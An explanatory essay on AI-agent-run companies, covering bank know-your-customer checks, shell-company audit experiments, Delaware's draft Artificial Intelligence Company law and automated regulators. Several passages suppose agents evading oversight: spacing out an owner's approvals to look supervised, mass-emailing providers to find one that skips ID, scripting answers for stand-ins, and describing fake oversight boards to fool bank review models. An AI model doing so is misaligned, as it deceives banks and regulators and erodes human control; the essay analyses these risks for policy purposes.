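Illinois would not require an audit of a business that rents a model from a developer and lets AI agents run its sales and accounts, because the business doesn't train a frontier model. An audit of the developer wouldn't establish who controls the business. But the business could advertise that it uses an audited developer's model, and customers might mistake this for approval of the business itself.

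If a government required audits of AI-run firms, the audits would need to check something a second auditor could remeasure, as the colleges did with pollution. "Adequate human oversight" is too vague, because two honest auditors could disagree about it. A better test would be to ask the named director, without warning, to stop a payment or reverse a decision, then record whether it happens and how long it takes. A director who only signs documents might not know how to do either. Another auditor could repeat the test a week later.

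Auditing every small online business would cost too much, but a public body could audit a random sample. If it audited one firm in 20 each year, a firm that traded for ten years would have a 40 percent chance of at least one audit. A firm that closed after two years would have only a 10 percent chance, so random audits would rarely reach short-lived firms unless some took place soon after registration. AI auditors could make more frequent checks affordable, but they would need checking too.

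## Do banks and company registrars notice when nobody is behind a firm?

Banks already have to ask who is behind every company that wants an account, so they don't need a new audit law to ask this about an AI-run firm. Lawmakers designed the checks to find people who hide behind companies, such as an official who keeps bribes in a company registered to a friend, but the checks often miss even these people. When researchers emailed thousands of businesses that set up companies for clients, nearly half of the replies offered a company without asking for proper identification. A firm whose owner is easy to find but decides nothing is even harder to notice, because that person can answer most of the bank's questions truthfully.

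### How a bank checks a company

Know-your-customer rules (KYC) oblige banks and some other businesses to establish who their customer is and who stands behind it. The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments, and national laws apply them to banks. For a company, the check has five steps:

1. Identify the company. The bank collects proof that it exists, its articles of incorporation and its registered address.
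2. Find its beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control it.
3. Verify them. The bank checks each person's identity, usually with a passport, and should also confirm that this person really is an owner.
4. Judge the risk, for example from the company's country and line of business. Riskier customers should get closer scrutiny.
5. Monitor the account, and ask questions when payments don't fit the business that the customer described.

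In the United States, step 2 covers everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, plus one person who controls it. That gives a company between one and five beneficial owners, according to NCUA's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, guidance from the regulator of American credit unions. A company with no 25 percent owner must still name a controlling person, and an AI agent doesn't qualify.

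Suppose Anna owns all of an AI-run firm that sells invoicing software. She collects the profits and never looks at how the agents run it. The firm passes step 1 because it is properly registered, and steps 2 and 3 because Anna is a real person and its real owner. She names herself as the controlling person, although that should be someone with significant responsibility for managing the company. The bank should then ask what she actually does. But NCUA notes that banks may rely on what customers tell them about their beneficial owners, so the bank will probably accept what she says. Step 4 reveals nothing unless the bank asks how the firm makes decisions, and in step 5 the payments look like those of any other seller of invoicing software.

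Now suppose a stranger set up the firm and pays Anna $50 a month to use her name. The bank should reject this application at step 3, because her passport proves her identity but not that she owns the firm. Whether it does depends on how thoroughly it checks.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks mainly establish who owns a company and profits from it. A perfect check would catch someone who only lends her name to a firm, but it could still approve a firm whose real owner ignores it.

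### 21 clients who didn't exist

Many people buy companies from corporate service providers, businesses that file the paperwork and often supply stand-in directors. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* tested whether these providers check their clients. Around 2010 and 2011, the researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants, who each wanted a company, stressed confidentiality and asked which identity documents they would need.

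In 48 percent of the replies, the provider offered a company without asking for a certified copy of an official photo document, and in 22 percent it asked for no identification at all. One provider had answered an earlier inquiry by explaining that "no information is taken, so none can be given". These providers could have formed companies for people who didn't exist without finding out.

The researchers assigned the clients to providers at random, so differences in the responses must come from the emails or from chance. The table shows results calculated from their counts for three kinds of client, mostly outside the United States.

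| Supposed client | Emails with no reply | Replies asking for no ID | Replies asking for some ID | Replies asking for certified ID | Replies refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant from a low-risk country, such as Sweden | 45% | 16% | 30% | 34% | 20% |
| Government procurement consultant from a country with high perceived corruption, such as Uzbekistan | 54% | 19% | 30% | 33% | 18% |
| Consultant to Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, from a country such as Yemen | 58% | 13% | 26% | 37% | 24% |

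FATF's standards call for closer checks on riskier clients, but the main difference in practice was that providers ignored those clients more often. About a third of replies asked for certified identification, regardless of who had written. Findley and colleagues report that signs of corruption made providers less likely to ask for it. Providers did ask in response to 15 percent of all emails with such signs, against 19 percent of those without, but the gap nearly disappears when only replies are counted.

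To test whether providers ignored emails as a polite way of turning away suspicious clients, the researchers sent a harmless question to those that had never replied. Of the ones outside the United States, 91 percent ignored that too, so most of the silence was habit. But habit doesn't explain why risky clients got fewer replies than others, because the emails were assigned to providers at random.

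Telling providers about the international rule made little difference. In the United States, mentioning the IRS, the federal tax agency, reduced offers to set up a company without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. Outside the United States, offering to pay extra for confidentiality seems to have reduced requests for certified identification from 19 to 14 percent of emails.

Providers in rich countries were the least likely to ask for identification. On average, a client had to approach about eight of them to find one that asked for none, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. In the separate American sample, only 10 of 1,722 providers asked for certified documents. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, used data on 1,639 firms and also found providers in rich countries less compliant.

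Those averages mattered more when a person had to write each email. An AI agent could write to 50 tax-haven providers in minutes. If one in 25 asks for nothing, the agent has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that does so (1 − 0.96⁵⁰), assuming their answers are independent.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter laws. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that offers that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, while requests for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. They warn that the two rounds covered different providers, so conditions may not have worsened, but the results show no sign of improvement.

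### Asking 5,000 banks for an account

Banks have more to lose than company sellers, since regulators have fined some of them billions of dollars for handling dirty money. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) studied whether the risk of fines makes banks more careful. They set up about a dozen real companies in places that suggest different risks, including New Zealand, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan, and requested accounts from about 5,000 banks.

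*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, reports 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails. Banks were more likely to refuse or ignore companies linked to Pakistan, which the researchers chose to suggest a risk of terrorist financing, and companies whose owner insisted on secrecy. The banks did not ask these companies for more proof of who owned them. Apart from these cases, risk made little difference. Banks also treated a company with $500,000 of business much like one with $30 million.

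The published version is milder than the draft. Its abstract, reproduced in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk", but with small effects. Before the results were known, 116 scholars of international political economy predicted many more differences between customers, and much larger ones, than the study found.

Findley and colleagues suggest that bank employees work from a checklist and handle every new company in the same way, which is efficient but leaves little room for judging each customer. They also report that FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, complained in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had a "100% failure rate" and too often became a matter of ticking boxes.

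If this explanation is right, a bank will treat an AI-run firm as an ordinary customer as long as the firm completes the usual form. It would also mean that one new rule, such as "refuse companies managed by AI", could exclude every firm that admits AI manages it. Banks that only accept or reject customers are unlikely to offer an unusual firm an account with closer supervision.

In the draft, the emails came from research assistants who represented the companies but did not own them. The finding most relevant to AI-run firms is that about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not insist on the owner's, so the assistant's passport would have been enough. An AI agent applying on a firm's behalf has no passport, so a person would have to provide theirs. At the banks that did not insist on the owner's documents, that person would not need to own or run the firm.

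### What a first reply leaves out

These experiments measured what businesses did, which is better evidence than asking bankers whether they follow the rules. But a first reply doesn't show whether a bank would open an account, because the employee who answers an inquiry may ask for very little and a compliance department may then reject the application. The researchers in *Global Shell Games* never bought a company. Sharman (2010), in *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, went further by trying to form companies without proof of identity and then open accounts for them, but such studies cover dozens of providers at most.

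More than three-quarters of the emails to banks also went unanswered. If the banks that didn't reply are stricter than those that did, the replies make banks look laxer than they are. But when the researchers tried to telephone 95 banks that had not answered an earlier test email, they could not reach most of them, which suggests that banks failed to reply more out of disorganization than caution.

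Emails also can't test step 5, because there is no account to monitor. A bank might approve a firm with a borrowed name and become suspicious months later, when the named owner can't explain a payment. The bank experiment also had a real owner, one of the researchers. It shows how banks respond to obvious warning signs, but an AI-run firm with a local owner and an ordinary business might not show any.

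### Why most alarms would be false

A bank that screens for firms with nobody in charge could end up flagging mostly ordinary companies if such firms are rare. Suppose 10,000 companies apply in a year, and 100 of them have no real controller because the person on the form only lends a name. If the bank's check flags 80 percent of these firms and 5 percent of the others, it would flag 80 firms with no real controller and 495 ordinary companies. Only about 14 percent of the flagged companies would have no real controller.

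In general, if a share *p* of applicants have no real controller, and the check flags a share *t* of these and a share *w* of the rest, then

genuine share of alarms = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

The table uses a detection rate of 80 percent throughout. All of the rates are invented.

| Applicants with no real controller | Ordinary companies flagged by mistake | Alarms per 10,000 applicants | Genuine share |
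|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 508 | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 575 | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 179 | 45% |
| 10% | 5% | 1,250 | 64% |

When 14 percent of alarms are genuine, an employee finds about one real case in every seven investigations and may start to clear alarms without much thought. If each investigation costs $200, the bank spends about $1,440 for every firm it catches, probably more than it earns from most small accounts. A larger share of alarms is genuine when firms with nobody behind them are more common, so banks have the least reason to investigate while such firms are rare.

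A second check would help if it tested something different, but looking at the same passport twice would gain nothing. Suppose the bank phones everyone it has flagged, asks them to explain a recent business decision, and finds that this works as well as the original check. That would leave 64 genuine cases and about 25 ordinary companies, so 72 percent of the remaining suspects would be genuine. But the bank would now miss 36 of the 100 firms instead of 20. A stand-in could also get past the call by reading out an explanation that an agent had written.

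### Who signed for Manfred?

In spring 2026, the software project ClawBank announced that its AI agent, Manfred, had formed its own company. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) reports ClawBank's claims that Manfred obtained an employer identification number, which the IRS uses to identify businesses for tax, and holds an insured American bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Claw Times adds that Manfred applied online and got the number in seconds, without a human telling it what to do next. These claims come from the project and its developer, Justice Conder.

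Even if they are accurate, a person was probably involved. A company is created when somebody files papers with a state, not when it gets a tax number. The IRS also requires almost every applicant to name a "responsible party", who must be human, and the online form asks for that person's own taxpayer number. So if Manfred applied online, it must have entered somebody's number. The bank should then have asked for a controlling person. Manfred's own name and profile picture would not satisfy step 3. Its full name, Manfred Macx, comes from a science fiction novel, and the picture shows a fictional television presenter.

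Griffin does not name the person who passed the bank's identity check, but notes that a human developer is behind ClawBank and that American law still ties ownership and liability to people or registered entities. Most likely, the agent filled in the forms and a person supplied the identity. That would be an advance in automation, but it would not show that a bank had accepted a firm with nobody behind it.

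Meow, a San Francisco startup, sells a similar service to the public. Its chief executive writes in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) that an agent can form a company in any American state, open an account, issue a card and send an invoice, all within one conversation. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* reports, citing Meow, that the agent can also complete the KYC checks. However, an agent can fill in an identity check without being the person identified, and Arvanaghi does not specify whose identity Meow verifies.

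He does write that by default agents "cannot move money unilaterally". But the customer decides whether an agent may make transfers and sets the daily and per-payment limits, so a customer could choose loose limits and leave the agent alone. How much a human controls would depend on these settings, which a registrar or a supplier can't see.

Two other products show the human's role more clearly. Bank of Bots lends to AI agents. According to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*, an agent applied for what the company calls the first such loan, signed with its own cryptographic key and received the money, but its human operator had passed the KYC check. Stripe, a payments company, lets owners decide when an agent's transfers need approval. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* gives the example of Kubrio, a children's creative platform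 whose founder is its only employee. He plans to let an agent pay contractors but will approve every payment himself.

A real owner may still have very little time for each firm. Arvanaghi suggests giving every new project its own company, and starting one before bed so that it is running by morning. Someone who worked 40 hours a week and owned 200 such companies could spend only 12 minutes a week on each. Every bank that checked would find a real owner with a genuine passport, but might not know about the other 199 companies.

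### What registrars check

A company register could show how many companies one person is responsible for, if it held reliable names. For years, most registers filed whatever people sent them. Findley and colleagues found that the British register once listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and a Mr XXXXXX.

Since November 2025, new company directors and people with significant control in Britain have had to verify their identity for Companies House, the company registrar. Existing ones got a year to do so. Each verified person receives a personal code, which can be used to link their roles in different companies. The check would stop an invented director such as Mr XXXXXX, but not a real person who lends their name to a firm, because it establishes only that the person exists, not that they run anything.

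The United States has moved the other way. ABA Banking Journal's *Demystifying beneficial ownership* (2022) describes a 2021 law that required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, with penalties of up to $500 a day and possible prison terms. In March 2025, the Treasury dropped this duty for companies formed in the United States and kept it only for some foreign ones. Banks still have their own KYC duties. But without those reports, they have no complete federal list to check a customer's answers against, and most states don't ask who owns a company when it registers.

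A new European Union anti-money-laundering regulation will apply directly in all member states from July 2027. It defines a beneficial owner as someone who holds at least 25 percent of a company or controls it by other means. If a bank can't find such a person, it must identify the company's senior managers instead. A firm with no human managers would have nobody to name, so the rule could expose it unless it named a stand-in. An owner who wanted to avoid questions could form the company in an American state and sell to Europeans online, but a European bank would still have to ask about its owners.

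### Know your agent

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks identify people and companies but don't record which software acts for them. "Know your agent" proposals would give each software agent a digital credential that a bank or shop could check. A useful credential would show at least who operates the agent, what it may do and how much it may spend, and the operator could cancel it.

Bank of Bots already offers something like this. Its agents get what The Paypers calls a cryptographic identity passport, along with a credit score based on their payment records. A cryptographic signature shows that whoever holds the key approved a contract, but not who will answer for it if the agent defaults, so a lender also needs a verified link from the key to a person or company. Lenders might skip that link if an agent has a good credit score.

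Credentials could also help when Anna owns her firm but ignores it. If agents identified themselves whenever they used an account, a bank could see how many payments the agents started and how many the owner approved. This would need a record like Meow's, which Arvanaghi writes logs agents' and humans' actions together. But it would work only if the agent identified itself. If Anna gave it her own password, the bank would see only Anna logging in, and the agent could space out her approvals to look like a careful manager's.

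## Can a new kind of company win acceptance by changing the rules?

An owner who leaves her firm to AI agents still has to name a person in control, because the bank's form doesn't let her list software. Legislators could start to change that by creating a kind of company that an AI agent may openly manage, and Delaware officials have drafted such a law. Business owners have won acceptance for new kinds of company before, but a state's approval was often not enough until a more powerful body, such as the tax authority, also accepted them. Delaware's draft would make AI-run firms easier to find, but only those that opt in. It would also protect their owners from some claims that owners of ordinary companies face.

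### How the limited liability company became ordinary

In the 1970s, Americans starting a business generally had to choose between a corporation and a partnership. A corporation protected its owners from the business's debts, but the government taxed its profits twice, once when the corporation earned them and again when it paid them out. Partners paid tax only once, but at least one of them had to be personally liable for the debts.

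The Hamilton Brothers Oil Company wanted both advantages. It had used a Panamanian type of company that offered something similar, and its advisers drafted an American version, the limited liability company (LLC). Alaska's legislature did not pass the proposal, but Wyoming's did in 1977.

Few businesses used the new form at first because it was unclear how the IRS would tax it. In 1980, the IRS agreed to treat Hamilton Brothers' company as a partnership, but it also proposed rules that would have denied this treatment to other LLCs. It later withdrew the proposed rules. By 1988, only Florida had copied Wyoming. That year, the IRS ruled that a Wyoming LLC could count as a partnership for tax, and within about a decade every state had an LLC law. The LLC is now the usual choice for a small American business.

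Wyoming's LLC was legal for 11 years before many people wanted it, because only the IRS could make it worth using. An AI-run firm may depend on banks in the same way. The LLC was also easier to accept than an AI-run firm would be. It changed who paid the taxes and the debts, but people still made the decisions, so a bank officer had little new to understand.

### Uber and Airbnb grew first

Hamilton Brothers asked for a law before relying on it. By contrast, *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies that start trading first, in markets where the rules are unclear or against them, and make changing the law a significant part of their business plan. Such a company tries to grow too big to ban before regulators respond. If regulators respond sooner, it asks its customers to object.

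Uber worked to shape the rules in many cities. In 2013, California's regulator created a new category for companies like it, with requirements for insurance and background checks on drivers. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed customers the long waits it predicted under the limit. The city dropped the plan. Airbnb won a law in San Francisco in 2014 that allowed people to rent out their homes for short stays. The next year, it spent about $8 million to help defeat a stricter proposal.

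Neither company's win was permanent. New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, and in 2023 it began enforcing a registration law that removed most of Airbnb's short-term listings in the city.

These cases suggest that the method works when customers like the service enough to complain to politicians, investors will pay for lawyers and fines, and the rules are mostly local, so that a victory in one city helps in the next. An AI-run seller of invoicing software has few of these advantages. Its customers may not know that AI runs it, and would probably switch sellers rather than write to a legislator. The rules that cause it the most trouble are banking rules, which are national. A platform such as Polsia, which hosts more than a thousand AI-run businesses, would be better placed because it could ask all their founders to lobby at once.

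### A company managed by an algorithm

In 2021, Wyoming let decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) register as a type of LLC, managed either by their members or by an algorithm. A DAO is a group whose members typically vote with digital tokens, and whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. These companies still needed a registered agent in the state, and an algorithm could manage one only if somebody could update the program.

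American CryptoFed was the first to register under Wyoming's law, but the state's approval did not make it acceptable to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. Within months, the commission began proceedings to stop it from registering its tokens.

Many of the best-known blockchain organizations kept using other arrangements, such as foundations in the Cayman Islands. In 2024, Wyoming added a second form, for nonprofit groups with at least 100 members. The token holders who govern Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange, voted to use it in 2025. So legislators may need more than one attempt to design a form that organizations want.

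Other states have recognized such organizations too. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal identity for AI agents, cites Tennessee's law and an article by Matt Blaszczyk whose title calls the states' competition "a race without a cause".

### Setting up an AI company in Delaware

The Delaware proposal is Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated June 2. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a legal entity that an AI agent manages, and a regulatory sandbox, a temporary program in which businesses may test AICs under state supervision. Suppose Anna, whose agents run her invoicing firm, wants to take part. The process has five steps:

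1. Anna's existing Delaware company applies, because individuals may not. It describes the test and its risks, discloses any criminal convictions of its key personnel, lists the state rules it wants to be exempt from and swears that it can shut the agent down.
2. A committee decides, normally within 30 days. Anna can't appeal to a court.
3. Her company files a certificate that names it as the AIC's only member, or owner, and states that an AI agent manages the business.
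4. The AIC trades for up to 24 months. It may deal only with organizations, so it could sell invoicing software to a plumbing company but not to a plumber who trades as an individual.
5. When the test ends, Anna's company winds it down and meets any remaining obligations to customers.

The sandbox would last 30 months, and the whole law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

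Much of the AIC is an ordinary LLC with an AI agent in the manager's place. The table compares the two.

| Part of an AIC | Counterpart in an ordinary LLC | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Member | The owner or owners | There may be only one |
| Manager | A manager, or the owners themselves | It must be an AI agent |
| Certificate of formation | The same document | It must declare AI management and describe the business |
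| Operating agreement | The owners' agreement | It must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training |
| Signed records | Minutes, if the owners keep them | They must cover every action the agent takes |
| Registered agent | The same role | It must also serve more than 50 ordinary entities |
| Minimum capital | Usually none | The Secretary of State sets the amount |

A registered agent accepts lawsuits and official mail for a company. An AIC's agent would need a Delaware office open during business hours, with a human officer, director or managing agent generally present, so that someone suing the AIC could hand the papers to a person. The agent would also have to serve more than 50 ordinary entities, which would stop people from setting up an agent only for AICs.

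Humans manage an AIC only temporarily, when the AI agent stops working or the owner removes it. The owner must then run the company and appoint another agent within 30 days. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for that long.

### What an AIC would owe, know and disclose

Owners would have to keep an AIC "adequately capitalized". It must be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. It must also hold a minimum amount, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State to set, in cash or safe short-term securities. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that amount. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $250,000 of liabilities would need more than $350,000 in assets.

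In return, the owner gets a liability shield. Suppose Anna's AIC has $350,001 in assets and its agent causes $1 million of damage to a customer's accounts. The customer might argue that an ordinary company was merely a tool of its owner, and courts occasionally accept this. That argument alone would fail against an AIC that had enough capital at the time.

Despite the shield, an owner is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do things that the owner knew, or should have known, were outside the AIC's stated purpose. "Willful" has an unusually broad meaning here, because it covers a person who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct.

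Another provision could undo much of the protection by requiring the owner to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized. The AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. A debt of $1 million would leave Anna's AIC short of capital, so the customer could argue that her company has to make up the difference. But a different section frees the owner from the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". If the draft became law unchanged, a court would have to decide which section prevails.

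Many laws depend on what a defendant knew or intended, and those tests are hard to apply to software. Under the draft, courts would presume that an AIC knows any fact that its agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. If an agent sold a solvent without a safety warning, and its training text had described the danger, the buyer would not have to find an employee who knew of the danger. This could make an AIC easier to sue than a human company. But modern models learn from so much text that an AIC might count as knowing almost everything. The presumptions also apply only to the agent and the AIC, so they would not help the buyer reach the owner's money.

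Before dealing with another organization, an AIC must disclose who its owner is and how to complain. It must also explain that the test is temporary, that the state does not endorse it and that its owner has a liability shield. The required disclosures don't include a plain statement that an AI agent makes the decisions. The company's name must contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, but "AIC" would mean little to someone who had never heard of the law.

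Under the draft, an AIC may do any lawful business except banking. The Delaware statute it refers to mainly covers taking deposits and issuing money, so an AIC could probably still make loans. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the main drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, chuckled and said "fair enough", but added that he didn't think a company would do that.

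### Safeguards that are not in the June draft

Some descriptions of the proposal include stronger controls. The law firm Fasken wrote in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) that each AIC must have limits encoded in its software and check every planned activity against them. A legislator cited in Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) said that an attorney would review the agent's logs. According to The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, a contract would bind the company only if its compliance system could prove that the agent had stayed within its authority.

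None of this is in the June draft, which requires signed records but no encoded limits, advance checks or attorney's review. The descriptions might reflect a later version, rules that officials plan to add, or the technology of Norm Ai, Delaware's partner in the project, which builds law and regulation into AI systems. On November 19, however, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) still linked to the June text and described the proposal as a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature.

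An encoded limit might stop an agent from making a $50,000 payment, while a signed record would only let officials find out about the payment afterwards, if they asked for the record and the agent had kept it honestly.

### Who proposed the AIC, and why

In July 2026, Norm Ai's founder, John Nay, and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the plan. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a recognizable legal identity makes an autonomous system "legible to law" and provides an entity that can be held responsible and liable for damages. They point out that people also contested the modern corporation when it was new. They warn that autonomous commerce will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if the United States offers it no home.

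Delaware would also earn money. The state collects more than $2 billion a year from the companies registered there, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez told a public meeting in June that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Two months earlier, the investor Mark Cuban had posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project.

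The sandbox would bring in little revenue. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so Delaware would need 200,000 of them to increase its revenue from companies by a tenth. It could reach that number only if the form became permanent and popular. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move the form from the sandbox into ordinary law if the tests go well.

The Secretary of State would also have a large say in whether the experiments go well. She would chair the committee that admits companies, appoint two of its other nine voting members and set the minimum capital. The governor would appoint four more members. The committee would have to publish a final report, but the public could not request the records that companies submit. An official whose budget gains from a successful experiment has a reason to judge it generously, much as auditors in Gujarat had a reason to go easy on the factories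 that paid them.

### Objections from scholars and Congress

Several law professors doubt that anyone needs the new form. In WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called it "a solution in search of a problem", and Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia saw no overall plan for handling the harm AI-run companies could cause. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Andrew Baker of the University of California expects "an overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed justification. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage people to use riskier models.

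Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to remove liability. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks it would be irresponsible for the leading state in company law to ignore the subject.

On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Meyer that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* reports that Comer also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. He asked for documents by November 9, going back to January 2025 and including officials' chats with AI. Meyer pointed out that the letter came just before an election and said he would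 wait for "the political winds" to die down.

Comer's suspicion has some basis. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework, and Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid Norm Ai's legal entity $10,000 for consulting in September. Norm Ai could profit if AICs needed compliance software like its own. However, Nay is not on the subcommittee that produced the draft, and practising lawyers have long helped write Delaware's company law.

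State legislators expect to consider the proposal after they return in January 2027. In late October, the state's AI Commission still had questions and had not sent legislators the draft. Because the draft creates a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members in each chamber, which gives a determined minority a good chance of blocking it.

### Argentina keeps a human administrator

President Javier Milei's description of a company-law bill in Argentina suggests companies that need no people, but the bill's text keeps a human administrator. This is more cautious than Delaware's design, in which an AIC must give its registered agent the name of a "member representative", a person who acts for the owner but does not have to manage anything. A bank dealing with the Argentine company could at least question the administrator, though the administrator might only sign what the AI agents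 produce.

A president who talks about companies without people may help AI-run firms by making the idea more familiar, and perhaps more respectable, even if nobody can form such a company under the bill.

### Why one state's law can affect the others

A company doesn't have to incorporate in the state where it does business. *How to Count AIs* notes that the law of the state of incorporation determines whether a corporation exists and what it can do, within limits that other states may set. A firm could therefore form an AIC in Delaware and sell to businesses in Ohio. Delaware would collect the annual tax, but most of the people the firm might harm would live elsewhere.

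Lawyers have argued about the effects of this competition for decades. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that states attract companies by favouring managers over shareholders, which produces a race to the bottom. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose state let managers exploit them, giving managers a reason to choose good laws.

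Winter's reply works less well for AI-run firms. An organization that deals with an AIC can read the disclosures and ask for a lower price or a guarantee. But a stranger whose data the AIC's agent leaks has no agreement with the AIC to negotiate, so that risk doesn't make Delaware's form less attractive to owners. This objection applies to any company with limited liability, but it is stronger when the law makes the owner harder to reach.

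Fasken describes how Texas and Nevada have passed laws friendly to managers and drawn several prominent companies away from Delaware. If Delaware required a new kind of company to have large amounts of capital and strict supervision, another state could offer a version with looser requirements. The history of the LLC suggests that states quickly copy a form once it has proved useful.

Congress could end the competition by setting a national rule. Burns told Delaware Public Media that a federal takeover of company law could kill Delaware's business. Delaware therefore has a reason to be careful, because a scandal at one AIC could cost the state far more than it is likely to earn from the new form.

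### Into view, or under a lower bar?

No public register shows which companies AI agents run. If AICs existed, anyone could find them, because each certificate would declare that an AI agent manages the business. The state could inspect their records and shut the companies down. AICs would therefore be more legible than a firm like Anna's, which looks like any other small company.

But the certificate might not name any humans. It would name the AIC's owner, which in the sandbox has to be another organization, and if that organization is an LLC, Delaware does not require it to list its owners publicly. State officials would know more, since applications include the names of key personnel, but those records would be confidential. *How to Count AIs* proposes a registry of "A-corps" that would publicly tie AI agents' actions to known humans, so outsiders would learn much more about who is responsible.

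Registration is also voluntary, and an AI-run firm can already operate as an ordinary LLC if its human owner signs the forms. Patibanda-Sanchez thought the "human touches" in Delaware's rules would probably stop an AI agent from starting an LLC itself, according to Government Technology, but a person can do that part. Most AI-run firms therefore have no need to go offshore, which weakens the argument that they will do so without a new kind of company.

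The firms that chose the new form might be the riskiest. Suppose an AIC costs $6,000 a year more than an LLC, with $1,000 in tax and $5,000 in lost earnings on the capital it has to hold. Suppose also that its stronger shield would block a $1 million claim against the owner. The shield is then worth the extra cost only if the yearly chance of such a claim is above 0.6 percent. A firm with a 0.1 percent chance would gain $1,000 a year on average from the shield and stay an LLC, while a firm with a 2 percent chance would gain $20,000 and become an AIC.

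That could be an argument for the sandbox, because risky firms most need supervision. The argument depends on whether the committee can recognize them and is willing to turn them away. If the form later became permanent and anyone could use it without applying, firms would still get the shield but might escape much of the supervision.

Delaware's draft law would not require a bank to accept an AIC, and both the bank and the IRS would still ask for a human's name. If anything, the draft gives banks more influence, because an AIC has to hold its minimum capital in cash or short-term securities, and the definition of cash includes bank deposits but does not mention stablecoins. The company Cuban imagined, with only an AI agent and digital tokens, would probably not qualify.

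## What happens when regulators and banks are automated too?

Delaware's draft law would require an AIC to keep a signed record of every action its agent takes. An agent that acted once a minute would produce about 43,000 records a month, and an official who spent ten seconds on each would need 120 hours to read them. Officials would almost certainly use software instead, and banks have similar reasons to automate their checks. Software could be stricter than people because it could examine every firm instead of a few. But in experiments, language models have preferred text written by models and have often made the same mistakes as each other. So a firm with nobody in charge that got past one bank's model might get past many other banks' models.

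### How the constraint could weaken

The theory of legitimacy assumes that people judge companies. Replacing those people with models could undermine it in five steps:

1. Banks, regulators and customers constrain a firm because they can refuse to deal with it.
2. While people make these decisions, a firm gains from having a form that people recognize, such as a named director who answers for what it does.
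3. Once a model makes them, the firm gains from whatever the model accepts.
4. What the model accepts may drift away from what people want, as developers update models and firms look for cheaper ways to pass.
5. If the employees who used to read the applications have moved to other work, nobody is in a position to notice.

Suppose a bank wants evidence that a person can overrule a firm's agents, and the AI model it uses to review applications tends to approve those that describe an oversight board. Firms discover this, and their agents start describing oversight boards. The bank's approval figures look normal, so its managers see no reason to read the applications. This is one way people could gradually lose influence, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

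Firms would still grow alike, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts, because they would depend on the same regulators and banks. But they would converge on a form that suits the models reviewing them. That form might still be a human one, since models learn from human text and may also treat a director as a normal part of a company. However, a model that reads an application has only a description of the director, which an agent can write.

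### How far has automation gone?

Banks have used software for decades to compare customers' names with sanctions lists and to flag unusual payments. Many also use it to read a new customer's passport and compare the photograph with the customer's face. Financial regulators use software to pick out company filings that deserve a closer look. Typically, the software sorts the cases and a person decides the difficult ones. It is much less clear how often a bank or regulator lets a language model accept or reject a company by itself.

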